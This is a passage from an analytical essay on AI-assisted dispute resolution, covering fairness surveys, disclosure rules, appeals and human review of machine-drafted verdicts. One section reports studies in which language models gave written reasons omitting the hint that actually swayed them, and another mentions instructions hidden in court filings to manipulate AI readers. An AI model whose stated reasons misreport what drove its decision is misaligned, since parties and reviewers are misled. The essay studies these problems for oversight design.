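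These figures are encouraging but dated. HiiL put the median time to resolve a small claim at 57 days, while the average for all disputes closed in 2024/25 was 277. The two measures differ, but the slowdown is large enough that probably fewer than 84% would call the process timely now. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for January includes a suggestion to resolve issues faster, and in it the tribunal wrote that it was trying to improve timeliness.

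The monthly samples are small. The Civil Resolution Tribunal reports receiving 50 responses in January 2026, 56 in April and 28 in August, when each response accounted for nearly four percentage points. It described satisfaction as "strong in most areas" in all three months. If 91% of 50 respondents called the process fair, the 95% confidence interval would be about 80% to 96%.

Bias in who responds is a bigger problem than random error. At its 2024/25 pace, the tribunal closes about 580 disputes a month, each with at least two parties, so 50 responses would come from roughly 4% of the parties. People with strong feelings may be more likely to reply, and winners may be more likely to stay in touch. Someone who lost by default without seeing the claim is very unlikely to fill in a survey, although they have the best reason to call the process unfair. Publishing the results separately for winners,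 losers and people who lost by default would make them much more useful.

A separate study reported in Chaire Lexum's *Survey finds British Columbia’s Civil Resolution Tribunal improves access to justice* had more mixed results. Some users found the rules and the tribunal's messages unclear, and the process hard for an ordinary person to navigate. The study recommended guides to the process and a larger role for clinic and volunteer lawyers.

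Humans decide the tribunal's cases, so none of this measures how parties react to a machine's verdict. In their comments, users said they liked filing from home and praised the staff. One user in January found it easy "to reach a human on the telephone", and in April, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, another "felt valued and respected throughout the process". The tribunal chose which comments to publish, so they cannot show how common these views are. They fit Tyler's claim that respectful treatment matters to people, and suggest that a forum might keep much of its goodwill if it automated the forms but kept people answering the phone.

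### From ratings to payment

Tyler argued that people are more likely to obey authorities they consider fair, which is partly why courts care about perceived fairness. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn that robot judges could therefore save money on judging but lose some of those savings if people disobey their rulings. Their experiments could not test this, because they used an imaginary person and gave participants no order to obey.

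If machine verdicts lowered the share of judgments that traders obey by five percentage points, 50 more customers in every 1,000 judgments would need a bailiff at £94 each, a total of £4,700. Automation would cover that cost if it saved £4.70 a case, though this rough calculation leaves out customers who give up and never get their money. The five-point drop is invented, but a real forum could measure the effect by randomly assigning disputes to a human or to software and recording who paid.

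A marketplace company moves the money whether or not the losing side thinks the verdict is fair. People who resent a verdict may still protest, as small sellers did at Temu's office in Guangzhou. A company that worries more about losing buyers than sellers has much more reason to find out what makes buyers feel well treated than what makes sellers feel that way.

Fairness ratings can still reveal that people do not understand a forum's notices, that they feel nobody listened, or that one group trusts the forum much less than another. But they cannot show that its verdicts are right. The camera story never establishes whether the lens had a smudge, so participants could not have known whether John deserved his refund. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia acknowledge that a forum could exploit perceptions of fairness with "extensive hearings that do nothing to change the outcome" or with soothing but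 untrue explanations.

A forum with an appeal stage could test whether its users' ratings reflect the quality of its decisions. It could ask losing parties to rate the first decision before they know the result of the appeal, then compare the ratings of overturned decisions with those of upheld ones. If the ratings were about the same, the forum would know that its users cannot tell its good verdicts from its bad ones, and it should not cite their satisfaction as proof of quality.

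## Notice, reasons and records

Losing parties can tell whether a verdict is sound only if the forum shows them how it reached its decision. Forums and regulators usually call this transparency, a word that covers four things people need at different times.

| What people get | Who needs it most | When | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Both parties | Before they commit to the forum or send evidence | Choose another route, or prepare evidence the software can read |
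| Reasons | The loser | With the verdict | Find a mistake and answer it |
| A log | Whoever reviews the case | After a challenge | Reconstruct what the software and the staff did |
| Public figures | Regulators, consumer groups and future parties | Every few months | Spot a tilt that no single case reveals |

A forum can provide some of notice, reasons and records without providing all three. The American Arbitration Association, for example, gives the parties notice and brief reasons but seems to publish no figures on its drafts.

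### Telling the parties beforehand

A useful notice to the customer whose £400 table never came could be very short: a program will draft the decision and a member of staff will sign it; the program reads text and photographs but not video; and the seller has to prove delivery. A customer with doorbell footage of an empty porch would then know to send stills and describe the rest in writing. The same information would come too late to help in the letter announcing the verdict. The EU's revised directive on consumer ADR includes a duty to inform parties about automation.

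The Kleros team behind the Lemon experiment wants the notice to name the model as well. In Wolters Kluwer, they propose recording the model and its version, just as arbitrators' names are already recorded. They also propose lists of approved models and a way to object to a model. These measures are meant to stop a company from simply choosing the version that favours it.

The model's name would mean little to most customers, who can do more with one sentence about who has to prove what. The name is more useful to a consumer group comparing results across versions, or to a reviewer trying to repeat the decision. It is still only part of the explanation, because the forum's instructions also shape the verdict.

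### Brazil's rule

Brazil has separated notice from records. Its courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, and its judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day, according to a study that Briggs cites. In its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which regulates the courts, counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts.

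Under CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), a judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically register the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. An amendment, *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), changed only the article on the council's AI oversight committee, so the rule stands.

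Courts must also tell the public in plain language when their services use AI, and the main screen of an electronic case system must list the models in use and their versions. Litigants learn from this general notice that the court uses a certain model, but not that it drafted the paragraph rejecting their evidence. Courts must update the list once a year or after a significant change. A court administrator might not consider a move from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 significant, although it reversed 11 of Lemon's 99 verdicts.

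Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to council data that Motta reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026). The others may include judges who disclose it occasionally and perhaps some who don't use it. In *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, Queiroz (2026) describes a new manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges. Under the manual, AI can help at almost every stage of preparing a decision without the parties being told. It also warns judges not to let the tool present one side's allegation as an established fact. A party who knew that a tool had summarised the file could check for the same mistake.

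Disclosure is optional, perhaps because the resolution calls for transparency that does not harm the "credibility" of judicial decisions. The risk to credibility is realistic, because people rate decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair. But if a court leaves out a fact to protect its credibility, it gains accepted legitimacy and loses justified legitimacy. Briggs wants "complete transparency" about how far AI assists or replaces judges, so that practice does not diverge from what the public expects. At least one British tax judge has already stated in a decision that AI helped to produce it.

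The court of the Brazilian state of Amazonas has gone further than the council. In July 2026 it approved a rule that requires judges and staff to declare AI use that influences a decision (Júnior, *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado*, 2026). Those who don't can face warnings or disciplinary proceedings. The declaration goes into the court's case-management system, and it helps the parties only if they can see it. The rule exempts proofreading, translation and "organisational" summaries. Exempting summaries is risky, because one wrong date in a summary could have defeated the café owner's whole defence over the loose tiles.

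### Two refusals of the same refund

Suppose the joiner says he delivered the table by van, and the forum finds for him. The customer might get this letter:

> We have reviewed everything that you and the seller sent us. The evidence supports the seller's account, so we cannot offer a refund under our guarantee policy. We understand that this will be disappointing.

Or the customer might get this one:

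> You paid £400 for an oak table, due by 16 May. The seller says he delivered it on 14 May. He sent a photograph, dated that day, of a table in a hallway beside a door numbered 12. You say that nothing came and that the hallway is not yours. Under our rules the seller has to prove delivery, and a dated photograph of the item at the buyer's address is enough. You live at number 12, so we concluded that the photograph shows your hallway. You told us that yours looks different but sent no picture of it. A picture showing a different door or floor would have changed our decision.

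The customer can answer the first letter only by repeating that nothing came. The second sets out the facts found, the rule, and why the customer's argument failed, so the customer can respond with a photograph of the hallway or point out that the next street also has a number 12. The customer can also see from the second letter that the forum's conclusion is rather weak. Henning and Langenbach found that even an empty reason raises fairness ratings, so satisfaction surveys may not prompt a forum to switch from the first letter to the second.

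### Written reasons and real causes

The second letter could still misdescribe how the program reached its verdict. A language model's reasons are more text generated by the same model, and they may not include the factors that determined the result.

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. They looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is honest.

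In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also from 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planting hints. They asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. On 13% of such pairs, GPT-4o-mini tended to give the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04% of pairs in its extended reasoning mode. So a model can make this error very rarely and still fail to mention a hint. Both papers tested models that are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

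In a refund dispute, the hint could be a line in the joiner's statement mentioning that the platform has found for him in 40 earlier cases. The model might be swayed by that line and still cite only the photograph in its letter.

Human judges also justify their decisions after the fact. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in a 1929 article that he decided by hunch and then looked for reasons to support the hunch. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, the defendant's apparent character swayed the federal judges, but their written reasons dealt with precedent and policy, not his character. His character had little effect on GPT-4o's decisions when it was given the same file, so in that case the judges' reasons were probably less faithful than GPT-4o's.

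Reasons are useful even if they don't describe how the judge or model reached the decision, just as a mathematical proof is valid however its author found it. A reader can check whether the photograph shows a number 12, whether the forum has the rule it cites, and whether the conclusion follows. These checks fail in close cases, where a decider can write sound reasons for either side, as the three models did on the divided US appeals. A forum that always resolved such cases in the company's favour could write an unobjectionable letter every time. Only comparing many cases, or rerunning one with a detail changed, would expose the bias.

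### The refused phone contract

An explanation can also differ from the real decision when the software is simpler. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and showed her a score that suggested very good credit. A Vienna court saw clear signs that the operator had used a different assessment.

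The CJEU held that she could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be short and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The last sentence of the letter about the hallway gives this kind of explanation.

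The ruling covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a human being. It gives people a right to ask about the use of their personal data, but does not oblige a forum to give reasons for every verdict. The joiner could probably use the ruling if he traded under his own name and a program in the EU closed his account with no human involved, but a limited company could not. It is debatable whether losing a £400 refund is a significant enough effect.

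Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a verdict that a person signs seems to fall outside it. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender relies heavily on it. A lawyer could try the same argument about a draft award that an arbitrator signed without reading.

### What a reviewer needs

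Brazil's registration rule requires a record that a judge used AI, which is enough for statistics but not for finding out what went wrong in one case. For that, a reviewer needs the parties' submissions as the program received them, the instructions, the model's version and settings, and every change a person made, with the time and the person's name. The log should also keep every discarded draft. Otherwise a forum could run a close case five times and record only the verdict it preferred.

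With such a log, a reviewer can test a model's reasons in a way that isn't possible with a judge's. For example, the reviewer can run the case ten times with the line about the joiner's 40 earlier wins and ten times without it. If the joiner wins nine times with the line and three times without it, the line almost certainly mattered, whatever reason was stated in the letter. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 50 tries.

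The test works only while the old version of the model is still available, and suppliers retire models. Resolution 615 requires Brazilian courts that develop models to keep copies of the data sets used for each important version for at least a year after replacing that version. A forum that rents a model should get its supplier to promise to keep the model itself available for a similar period.

### Figures for the public

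Suppose a forum decides 10,000 disputes in a quarter, 300 losers appeal and 90 of them win. The forum can report a reversal rate of 30% of appeals or 0.9% of all decisions. Neither figure is its error rate, because most losers never appeal. To estimate the error rate, the forum would have to pick cases at random and have someone decide them again. If 32 verdicts in a sample of 400 turned out wrong, the error rate would be about 8%, give or take three points, or about 800 wrong verdicts that quarter.

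The annual report that Resolution 615 requires covers audit results and the state of AI in the courts, but its required contents don't include win rates or reversal rates. In Lemon's case, the win rate, published by model version, would have been the most revealing number.

### Working rules

1. Before the parties commit, tell them whether software will draft or decide, which model and version it is, what evidence it can read and who has to prove what. If the model changes during the case, tell them again.
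2. In every verdict, give the facts found, the evidence for them, the rule, and why the loser's main argument failed. Cut any sentence that would fit every other case equally well.
3. Seal the log when the verdict goes out, for example with a hash like the ones Chinese courts use, and keep it until the time for every appeal or lawsuit has passed.
4. Publish results every quarter by type of party and by model version, with defaults counted separately, alongside appeals, reversals and the findings of a random audit.

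### Secrets, gaming and cost

Companies such as Dun & Bradstreet have objected that openness gives away trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company must hand the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This ruled out an Austrian law that generally refused access whenever a business secret was at stake. Most of what the customer needs, such as a rule about photographs, is not secret anyway, because no business depends on hiding it. Brazil's courts may keep a product's source code out of the national register if its licence requires that, but they must still name the models, versions and suppliers.

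A better objection to disclosure is that it helps people game the system. Some gaming does no harm. Sellers who know that eBay relies on tracking records, for example, pay for tracked delivery. But publishing the number of empty-box claims that triggers a fraud check would tell fraudsters when to stop. The forum can keep that number secret and still tell an accused buyer about the eight earlier claims it held against them. The Rio manual also warns of instructions hidden in court filings to manipulate the AI that reads them, which is a reason to show the exact prompts only to auditors.

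Naming the model would also let a company with 1,000 disputes test ten versions of its standard defence on that model and use the best one every time, which a customer with one dispute would be unlikely to do. But the company sees enough verdicts to learn how the model tends to decide even if nobody names it, so secrecy mainly keeps information from the customer.

Cost is the weakest of the three objections. If each file takes up 20 megabytes with its photographs, a million disputes fill 20 terabytes, which costs around $400 a month to store at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. A model can write the longer letter cheaply. Human checking is the expensive part, since auditing 400 files for 20 minutes each at £15 an hour costs £2,000, or 20p for each of the quarter's 10,000 disputes. Auditors working at that speed would miss some mistakes, so the true error rate would probably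 be higher than they reported.

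## Appeal and human review

The second letter about the hallway tells the customer which picture would have changed the decision. That helps only if the forum accepts the picture after the verdict and lets the reviewer reverse the result. Many forums offer what they call an appeal, which can be anything from a form that stops a debt claim to a lawsuit before a senior judge.

### Four ways to challenge a verdict

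An *objection* cancels a verdict, or stops it taking effect, without anyone deciding whether it was right. A debtor who objects to an Estonian payment proposal need not give reasons, and the claim then goes to a judge or ends. In *internal review*, the organisation that decided the case reconsiders it. In an *appeal on the merits*, a higher authority decides whether the result was right. In *legality review*, a court checks only whether the decider applied the law properly and followed a fair procedure, so a judge may let a verdict stand despite thinking it mistaken.

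The table compares one example of each. The 40-day figure for an appeal from British Columbia's ordinary Small Claims Court comes from The Law Centre's *How to appeal an order made in Small Claims Court*.

| Route | Example | Cost and deadline | New evidence | Who looks again, and with what power | Does payment wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Estonian payment proposal | Cheap at first, though a lawsuit may follow; 15 days | Yes, in the lawsuit | A judge, who starts from scratch | Yes |
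| Internal review | Appeal within eBay | No fee; 30 days | Required | The company's own staff, who can reverse the result | Not necessarily |
| Appeal on the merits | Order of British Columbia's Small Claims Court | Court fees; 40 days | Usually only with permission | A higher court, which can replace the decision | Depends on the court |
| Legality review | Decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal | Court fees; 60 days | Rarely | A higher court, which often sends the case back | Only if the court orders it |

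An objection protects the loser best, but it suits only uncontested verdicts. Most debtors who receive a payment proposal don't contest it. If a marketplace let every loser cancel a refund decision without giving a reason, most would, and the decisions would settle few disputes.

Delaying payment until the review ends involves a similar trade-off. It helps a joiner who has wrongly lost £400 and may need the money next week, but it also helps one who rightly lost. A marketplace can avoid the problem by holding the money during the review, but a court can do that only if someone has paid the money into court.

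### Court review of a $700 claim

The customer in Vancouver who lost at the Civil Resolution Tribunal can ask the province's Supreme Court to review the decision. According to the tribunal's *What is a judicial review?*, the court generally overturns a decision only for serious errors or unfairness.

Under British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012), how closely a judge reviews the tribunal's decision depends on the type of question and the type of dispute. In a small claim, the judge decides questions of law afresh but must accept the tribunal's findings of fact unless no evidence supports them or they are unreasonable in light of all the evidence. A discretionary choice stands unless it is "patently unreasonable", meaning that the tribunal acted arbitrarily, in bad faith or for an improper purpose, relied mainly on irrelevant factors, or ignored a legal requirement. On procedure,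 the judge asks whether the tribunal acted fairly in all the circumstances. In condominium disputes, where the Act treats the tribunal as an expert, the judge also applies the "patently unreasonable" test to its findings of law and fact.

Suppose the tribunal believed the joiner's photograph of a table beside a door numbered 12. Even if the judge suspects that it shows somebody else's hallway, the finding stands, because the photograph is some evidence of delivery and a reasonable person could believe it. The customer normally can't add a picture of the real hallway at this stage, because the judge reviews the file that the tribunal had.

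A tribunal's order can survive court review despite factual errors, as it did in a dispute over a sick cat. A house-sitter from San Francisco fell out with a couple in Victoria, and the tribunal ordered her to pay C$3,134 plus fees and interest. She asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to set the order aside. In *Zysman v. Sims* (2024), the judge noted that the adjudicator had misidentified which spouse was on an important video call and dated some emails a year late, but dismissed her petition. By then, nearly 22 months had passed since she first filed her claim, and the husband had brought a lawyer to defend the award.

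The cost discourages most people well before that. Starting a case costs $200, plus $40 to swear an affidavit at the registry, according to the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Residential Tenancy Act* guide, which covers tenancy cases. Suppose a win in court recovers the $240 and sends the $700 claim back to the tribunal, where the customer has a 60% chance of winning the second time. The petition is then worth filing only if the chance of success in court exceeds about 36%, before counting the customer's time and the risk of paying the other side's costs. In a 2026 dispute over accident benefits, the court made a man with a modest income and no lawyer pay the public insurer's costs, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Yates v British Columbia (Civil Resolution Tribunal)* (2026). A joiner who lost would still have to pay the $700 after filing unless he got a separate court order, called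 a stay, as SupremeCourtBC.ca (2023) explains.

In 2024/25 the Civil Resolution Tribunal made 1,081 final decisions in small claims, and losing parties filed 18 applications for court review, fewer than two for every 100 decisions. The rate may be low because the decisions were good, or because few losing parties could afford to apply.

Court review does more to protect fair procedure than to correct individual results. In 2024 the court set aside a condominium decision in which the tribunal had decided on paper whether the council's president had approved an owner's alterations. The outcome depended on that disputed approval, and the tribunal had not shown that it considered whether it needed to hear from people directly. Because the parties had no lawyers, the court did not hold it against the owner that nobody had asked for a hearing. That reasoning would create difficulties for any documents-only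 process, including one in which a language model reads the documents. But the court does not always excuse a failure to ask. The same year it rejected a contractor's complaint that he had never been able to inspect a disputed ceiling, because he had not asked the tribunal to order an inspection.

### The European right to a human reviewer

Two EU laws give some losing parties a right to have a person look again, and they cover different forums.

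Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids companies from letting software alone make significant decisions about people. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law permits. A company relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If software closes a sole trader's marketplace account, the trader could therefore ask for a person to review the closure. Article 22 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require anyone outside the company to be involved. If an employee approves each closure with a click, the company can argue that the article doesn't apply, although regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful.

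*Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) revises the European Union's rules on consumer alternative dispute resolution (ADR). Under the new article 5(2)(d), an ADR body that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties in advance, clearly and accessibly, and must let them request a review of the outcome by a natural person from the same body. The rule applies whenever automated means play a part in the decision-making, so the parties keep this right even if a human signs a machine's draft.

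The preamble's definition of decision-making includes anything that influences whether the body accepts a dispute or how it decides the case, and excludes only purely administrative or technical tasks. This covers a program that rejects complaints as out of scope. It probably also covers one that summarises the file, although the Amazonas court in Brazil exempts such summaries from its own disclosure rule.

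The directive requires the reviewer to have legal knowledge and be independent and impartial, but it does not set out what the reviewer has to do, which weakens the right. One ADR body could have a lawyer reread the whole file and accept the new photograph of the hallway, while another could have a lawyer check the draft only for obvious mistakes, and both would be offering a review by a natural person. The directive also does not specify fees, deadlines, whether payment is suspended during the review, or whether the reviewer may be the same person who approved the first decision.

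That last gap matters because people seldom find fault with their own work. In the accident benefits dispute, the tribunal discovered in March 2026 that its staff had left four of the claimant's documents out of the file before a member ruled on his request for a medical examination. The same member then reviewed the documents and confirmed her ruling. She may have been right, and she passed two of them on to the medical examiner, but the claimant could not know what someone else would have decided from the complete file.

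Either side can request the review, so a trader with 1,000 cases could do so after every loss, while most customers let the matter drop. The directive covers only ADR bodies that national authorities have approved, not a marketplace's in-house decisions. Member states must pass the necessary laws by 20 March 2028 and apply them from 20 September 2028. A customer who loses an automated ADR case before then has only whatever review national law or the body's own rules provide.

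### Fifty million reversals

The largest published figures on appeals against online companies concern social media posts and accounts, not refunds. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires larger online platforms to give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions to remove a post, leave a reported one up or suspend an account. Platforms may not let software alone decide these complaints. The joiner could use this route if a marketplace took down his listing because of its content, but the customer could not use it to recover £400.

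Platforms reversed almost 50 million content moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that this was around 30% of the 165 million decisions users had contested. As with any appeal figures, the 30% is not an error rate. When people can complain for free in a few clicks, very many do, and a company reviewing its own decisions will admit to many mistakes.

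Under article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. In the first half of 2025 these bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions, according to Stieffatre, in *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50*. The fullest account comes from one of them, in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026:

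| How the case ended | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

Where the centre's staff could see the post, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 63% for harmful posts that the platform had left up and 52% for posts it had removed. The process mostly failed for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 requests to restore an account were eligible, but platforms supplied enough material for the centre to review fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those.

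When a platform doesn't respond, the centre decides in the user's favour, as British Columbia's tribunal does when a respondent is silent. Unlike the tribunal's decisions, the centre's are not binding. Platforms must engage with it in good faith, but they do not consistently report whether they have carried out its decisions, so a user can win by default after an average wait of 65 days and remain locked out. This suggests that an outside reviewer of refund disputes needs access to the company's file as well as independence from the company. For example, a reviewer who couldn't see the eight earlier empty-box claims on eBay could hardly judge whether the ninth was honest.

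Independence also depends on who pays the reviewer and who chooses it. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The centre's results don't suggest that it favours Meta. It overturned 55% of the removals it reviewed from Facebook, 47% from Instagram and 49% from TikTok. Users choose which certified body hears their case, and platforms pay most of the cost, so a body that wants more cases has a reason to please users. Which? worries that British ADR providers may instead favour businesses, because they compete for them as customers.

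### Sixty errors out of 800

Even a good appeal stage corrects few errors if most losing parties never use it. Suppose a forum issues 10,000 verdicts in a quarter and 8% of them, or 800, are wrong. If one in ten of the parties who wrongly lost appeal, and three in four of those 80 appeals succeed, the forum corrects 60 errors and leaves 740 uncorrected.

Suppose a forum wrongly decides against 800 parties, one in ten of them appeals, and reviewers correct 60 of those 80 decisions. Perfect reviewers would correct all 80. If two in ten appealed, the existing reviewers would correct 120. A forum with £1,000 to spend on its appeal stage should probably spend it on a clearer decision letter and a shorter appeal form before spending on better reviewers.

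Appeals can also favour repeat players even when the first verdicts treated both sides alike. Suppose the 800 errors fall equally on customers and sellers, 400 each, but sellers file 72 of the 80 appeals because they are repeat players who know the process. If three-quarters of each side's appeals succeed, 54 sellers and six customers get their money back. That leaves 346 wrongly defeated sellers and 394 wrongly defeated customers.

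A forum can look for errors without waiting for anyone to complain. In *automatic review*, certain verdicts always go to a person, such as unstable ones, which change when the software runs the case again. In a *random audit*, a person decides a sample of cases afresh. The next table assumes that a reviewer spends 20 minutes on a file, at a cost of £5, catches two thirds of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly reverses 1% of the right ones. It assumes that reviewers catch three quarters of the wrong verdicts on appeal, because the appellant points to the mistake. It further assumes that 220 people who rightly lost also appeal, and that the 1,100 unstable verdicts include 360 of the 800 errors.

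| Method | Files read | Cost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 300 | £1,500 | 60 | 2 | £25 |
| Automatic review of unstable verdicts | 1,100 | £5,500 | 240 | 7 | £23 |
| Random audit | 400 | £2,000 | 21 | 4 | £95 |
| A person reads everything | 10,000 | £50,000 | 533 | 92 | £94 |

The numbers are invented, and the result for automatic review depends heavily on how many of the unstable verdicts are wrong. If they were wrong only as often as the average verdict, the review would correct about 59 errors at a cost of £94 each, no better than reading files at random. It would also miss any verdict that the software gets wrong on every run.

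An audit can reveal errors that nobody complains about, even though it looks like poor value in the table. Suppose ten of the 21 mistakes it finds have the same cause: the program counted a parcel as delivered when the courier had left it at another address in the same postcode. At ten in 400, there were probably about 250 such verdicts that quarter. The forum can correct the rule, search its records for the same pattern and reopen those cases without waiting for the losers to write in. An appeal reviewer who sees three of these cases, weeks apart, might well treat them as isolated mistakes.

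The revised ADR directive does not require audits, and it allows ADR bodies to publish their activity reports every two years instead of every year. Regulators who want to find errors of this kind will have to ask for more than the directive requires.

### Approving a draft

That calculation assumes that reviewers check each draft carefully. But when 92% of drafts are right, careful checking usually turns up nothing, so reviewers have good reason to trust them. At 20 minutes a file, a reviewer sees one wrong draft about every four hours. If the program improves until only 1% of its drafts are wrong, that becomes one every 33 hours, nearly a working week. Better drafts leave fewer errors to miss, but they also make it harder for reviewers to stay alert.

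Doctors, too, can be misled by a machine's errors. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the rest, even though all of them had been trained to judge AI output critically. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient differs from deciding a refund dispute, but the result suggests that people who review automated verdicts may also miss errors, even when they are qualified and know the machine can be wrong.

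People do not always defer to a computer's advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge deciding on bail saw a computer's risk assessment. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. But a score is easier to set aside than a draft decision, because a judge who ignores the score still has the file and a view of the case. A judge who starts from a draft sees the facts that the program selected, in an order that leads to its conclusion, and may never learn of a fact it omitted.

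This is what worries Briggs about judges who only approve a draft. One way to tell who decided a case is to ask what the judge would have done if the draft had gone the other way. If the judge would have signed that one too, the program decided the case. If the judge would have noticed and changed it, the judge decided, even if the final text is word for word the machine's. The signature is the same either way, so neither the parties nor an appeal court can tell from the judgment who decided, which also explains how human-washing can succeed.

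Briggs also worries that judges will lose skill. They learn to weigh evidence by doing it, and a generation that only reviews drafts may gradually lose the ability to spot the errors in them. The loss would not be visible in any one case, so a forum might notice it only when its software failed and its staff had to decide cases on their own.

### Designing a review that can change the result

Reviewers' deference to the machine depends on how they work, which forums can change. Briggs mentions letting the judge write the draft and the AI check it. A *blind first view* applies the same idea to review. The reviewer reads what the parties sent, records a provisional result with a sentence of reasons, and only then sees the machine's draft. If the two differ, the reviewer has to explain the final choice.

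Some experimental evidence supports this. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did.

Vos's objection applies fully here, since a reviewer who reads the whole file first saves very little time. A forum could compromise by making one review in ten blind, to learn how many fewer decisions reviewers change when they see the draft first. Suppose blind reviewers disagree with the draft in 15% of files, while reviewers who see the draft first change only 3%. Some of the 12-point gap would be ordinary disagreement about close cases, but part of it would be mistakes that reviewers accepted because they had seen the draft.

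The time a reviewer has matters as much as the order of reading. If managers expect 100 files a day, a reviewer has under five minutes for each, and examining the photographs alone may take longer. Reviewers can easily evade a minimum time per file by leaving the file open, so a daily limit on files probably works better.

Logging reviewers' changes makes it possible to check the rest of the review process. The log should separate changes to the result from changes to the wording, because a reviewer can edit the wording without questioning the verdict. Under the assumptions in the table, a careful reviewer would change the result in about one file in 16. The chance that such a reviewer would change no results in 100 files is below one in 600, so a record like that should be examined more closely.

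Forums can also test reviewers directly. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners spot them, and a forum could similarly add drafts with planted errors to the queue, using closed cases so that no party is harmed. Reviewers will probably resent this, as they may resent the blind first view. In Buçinca's experiment, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on the machine. Reviewers will therefore tend to read the draft first if a forum lets them choose how to work.

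## Who can authorise a machine to bind the parties

Careful review can make a verdict more accurate, but it does not explain why the loser must obey it. Suppose a retired judge lives next door to the customer, reads every message about the missing table and correctly concludes that the joiner owes £400. The joiner can ignore her. If a county court judge reaches the same conclusion, a bailiff can collect the money, because Parliament gave that judge the power to decide. The neighbour would also have some power to decide if the customer and the joiner had agreed to accept her decision.

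A machine could get its authority from the parties' consent or from a statute. Some writers suggest that the quality of its results could also be a source. A marketplace that holds the buyer's payment can carry out a verdict without settling where the machine's authority comes from, so the question matters most when the winner needs a court to make the loser pay.

### Choosing a machine as one chooses a law

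In arbitration, the parties can already choose the procedure, the decider and the country whose law applies. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, argues that they can choose a machine in the same way. He would not impose machine verdicts on people who go to court, since they can claim a right to a human judge, but he sees little to worry about when the parties to an arbitration choose a machine themselves. He expects cost to persuade cautious parties to do so, at least in some cases.

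This argument is persuasive for the tiler and the café owner, who both run businesses, can see what the dispute is about before they agree, and can refuse. It is much less persuasive for someone buying a table online, who would be committed in advance by terms that hardly anyone reads.

Customers have good reason not to read the terms. Suppose one purchase in 100 leads to a dispute, and a clause sending disputes to a machine lowers the customer's chance of winning £400 by ten percentage points. The clause then costs the customer an average of 40p per purchase, while ten minutes spent reading the terms costs £2.50 at £15 an hour. A company that sells 100,000 tables on those terms gains £40,000, so it can afford a lawyer to write them.

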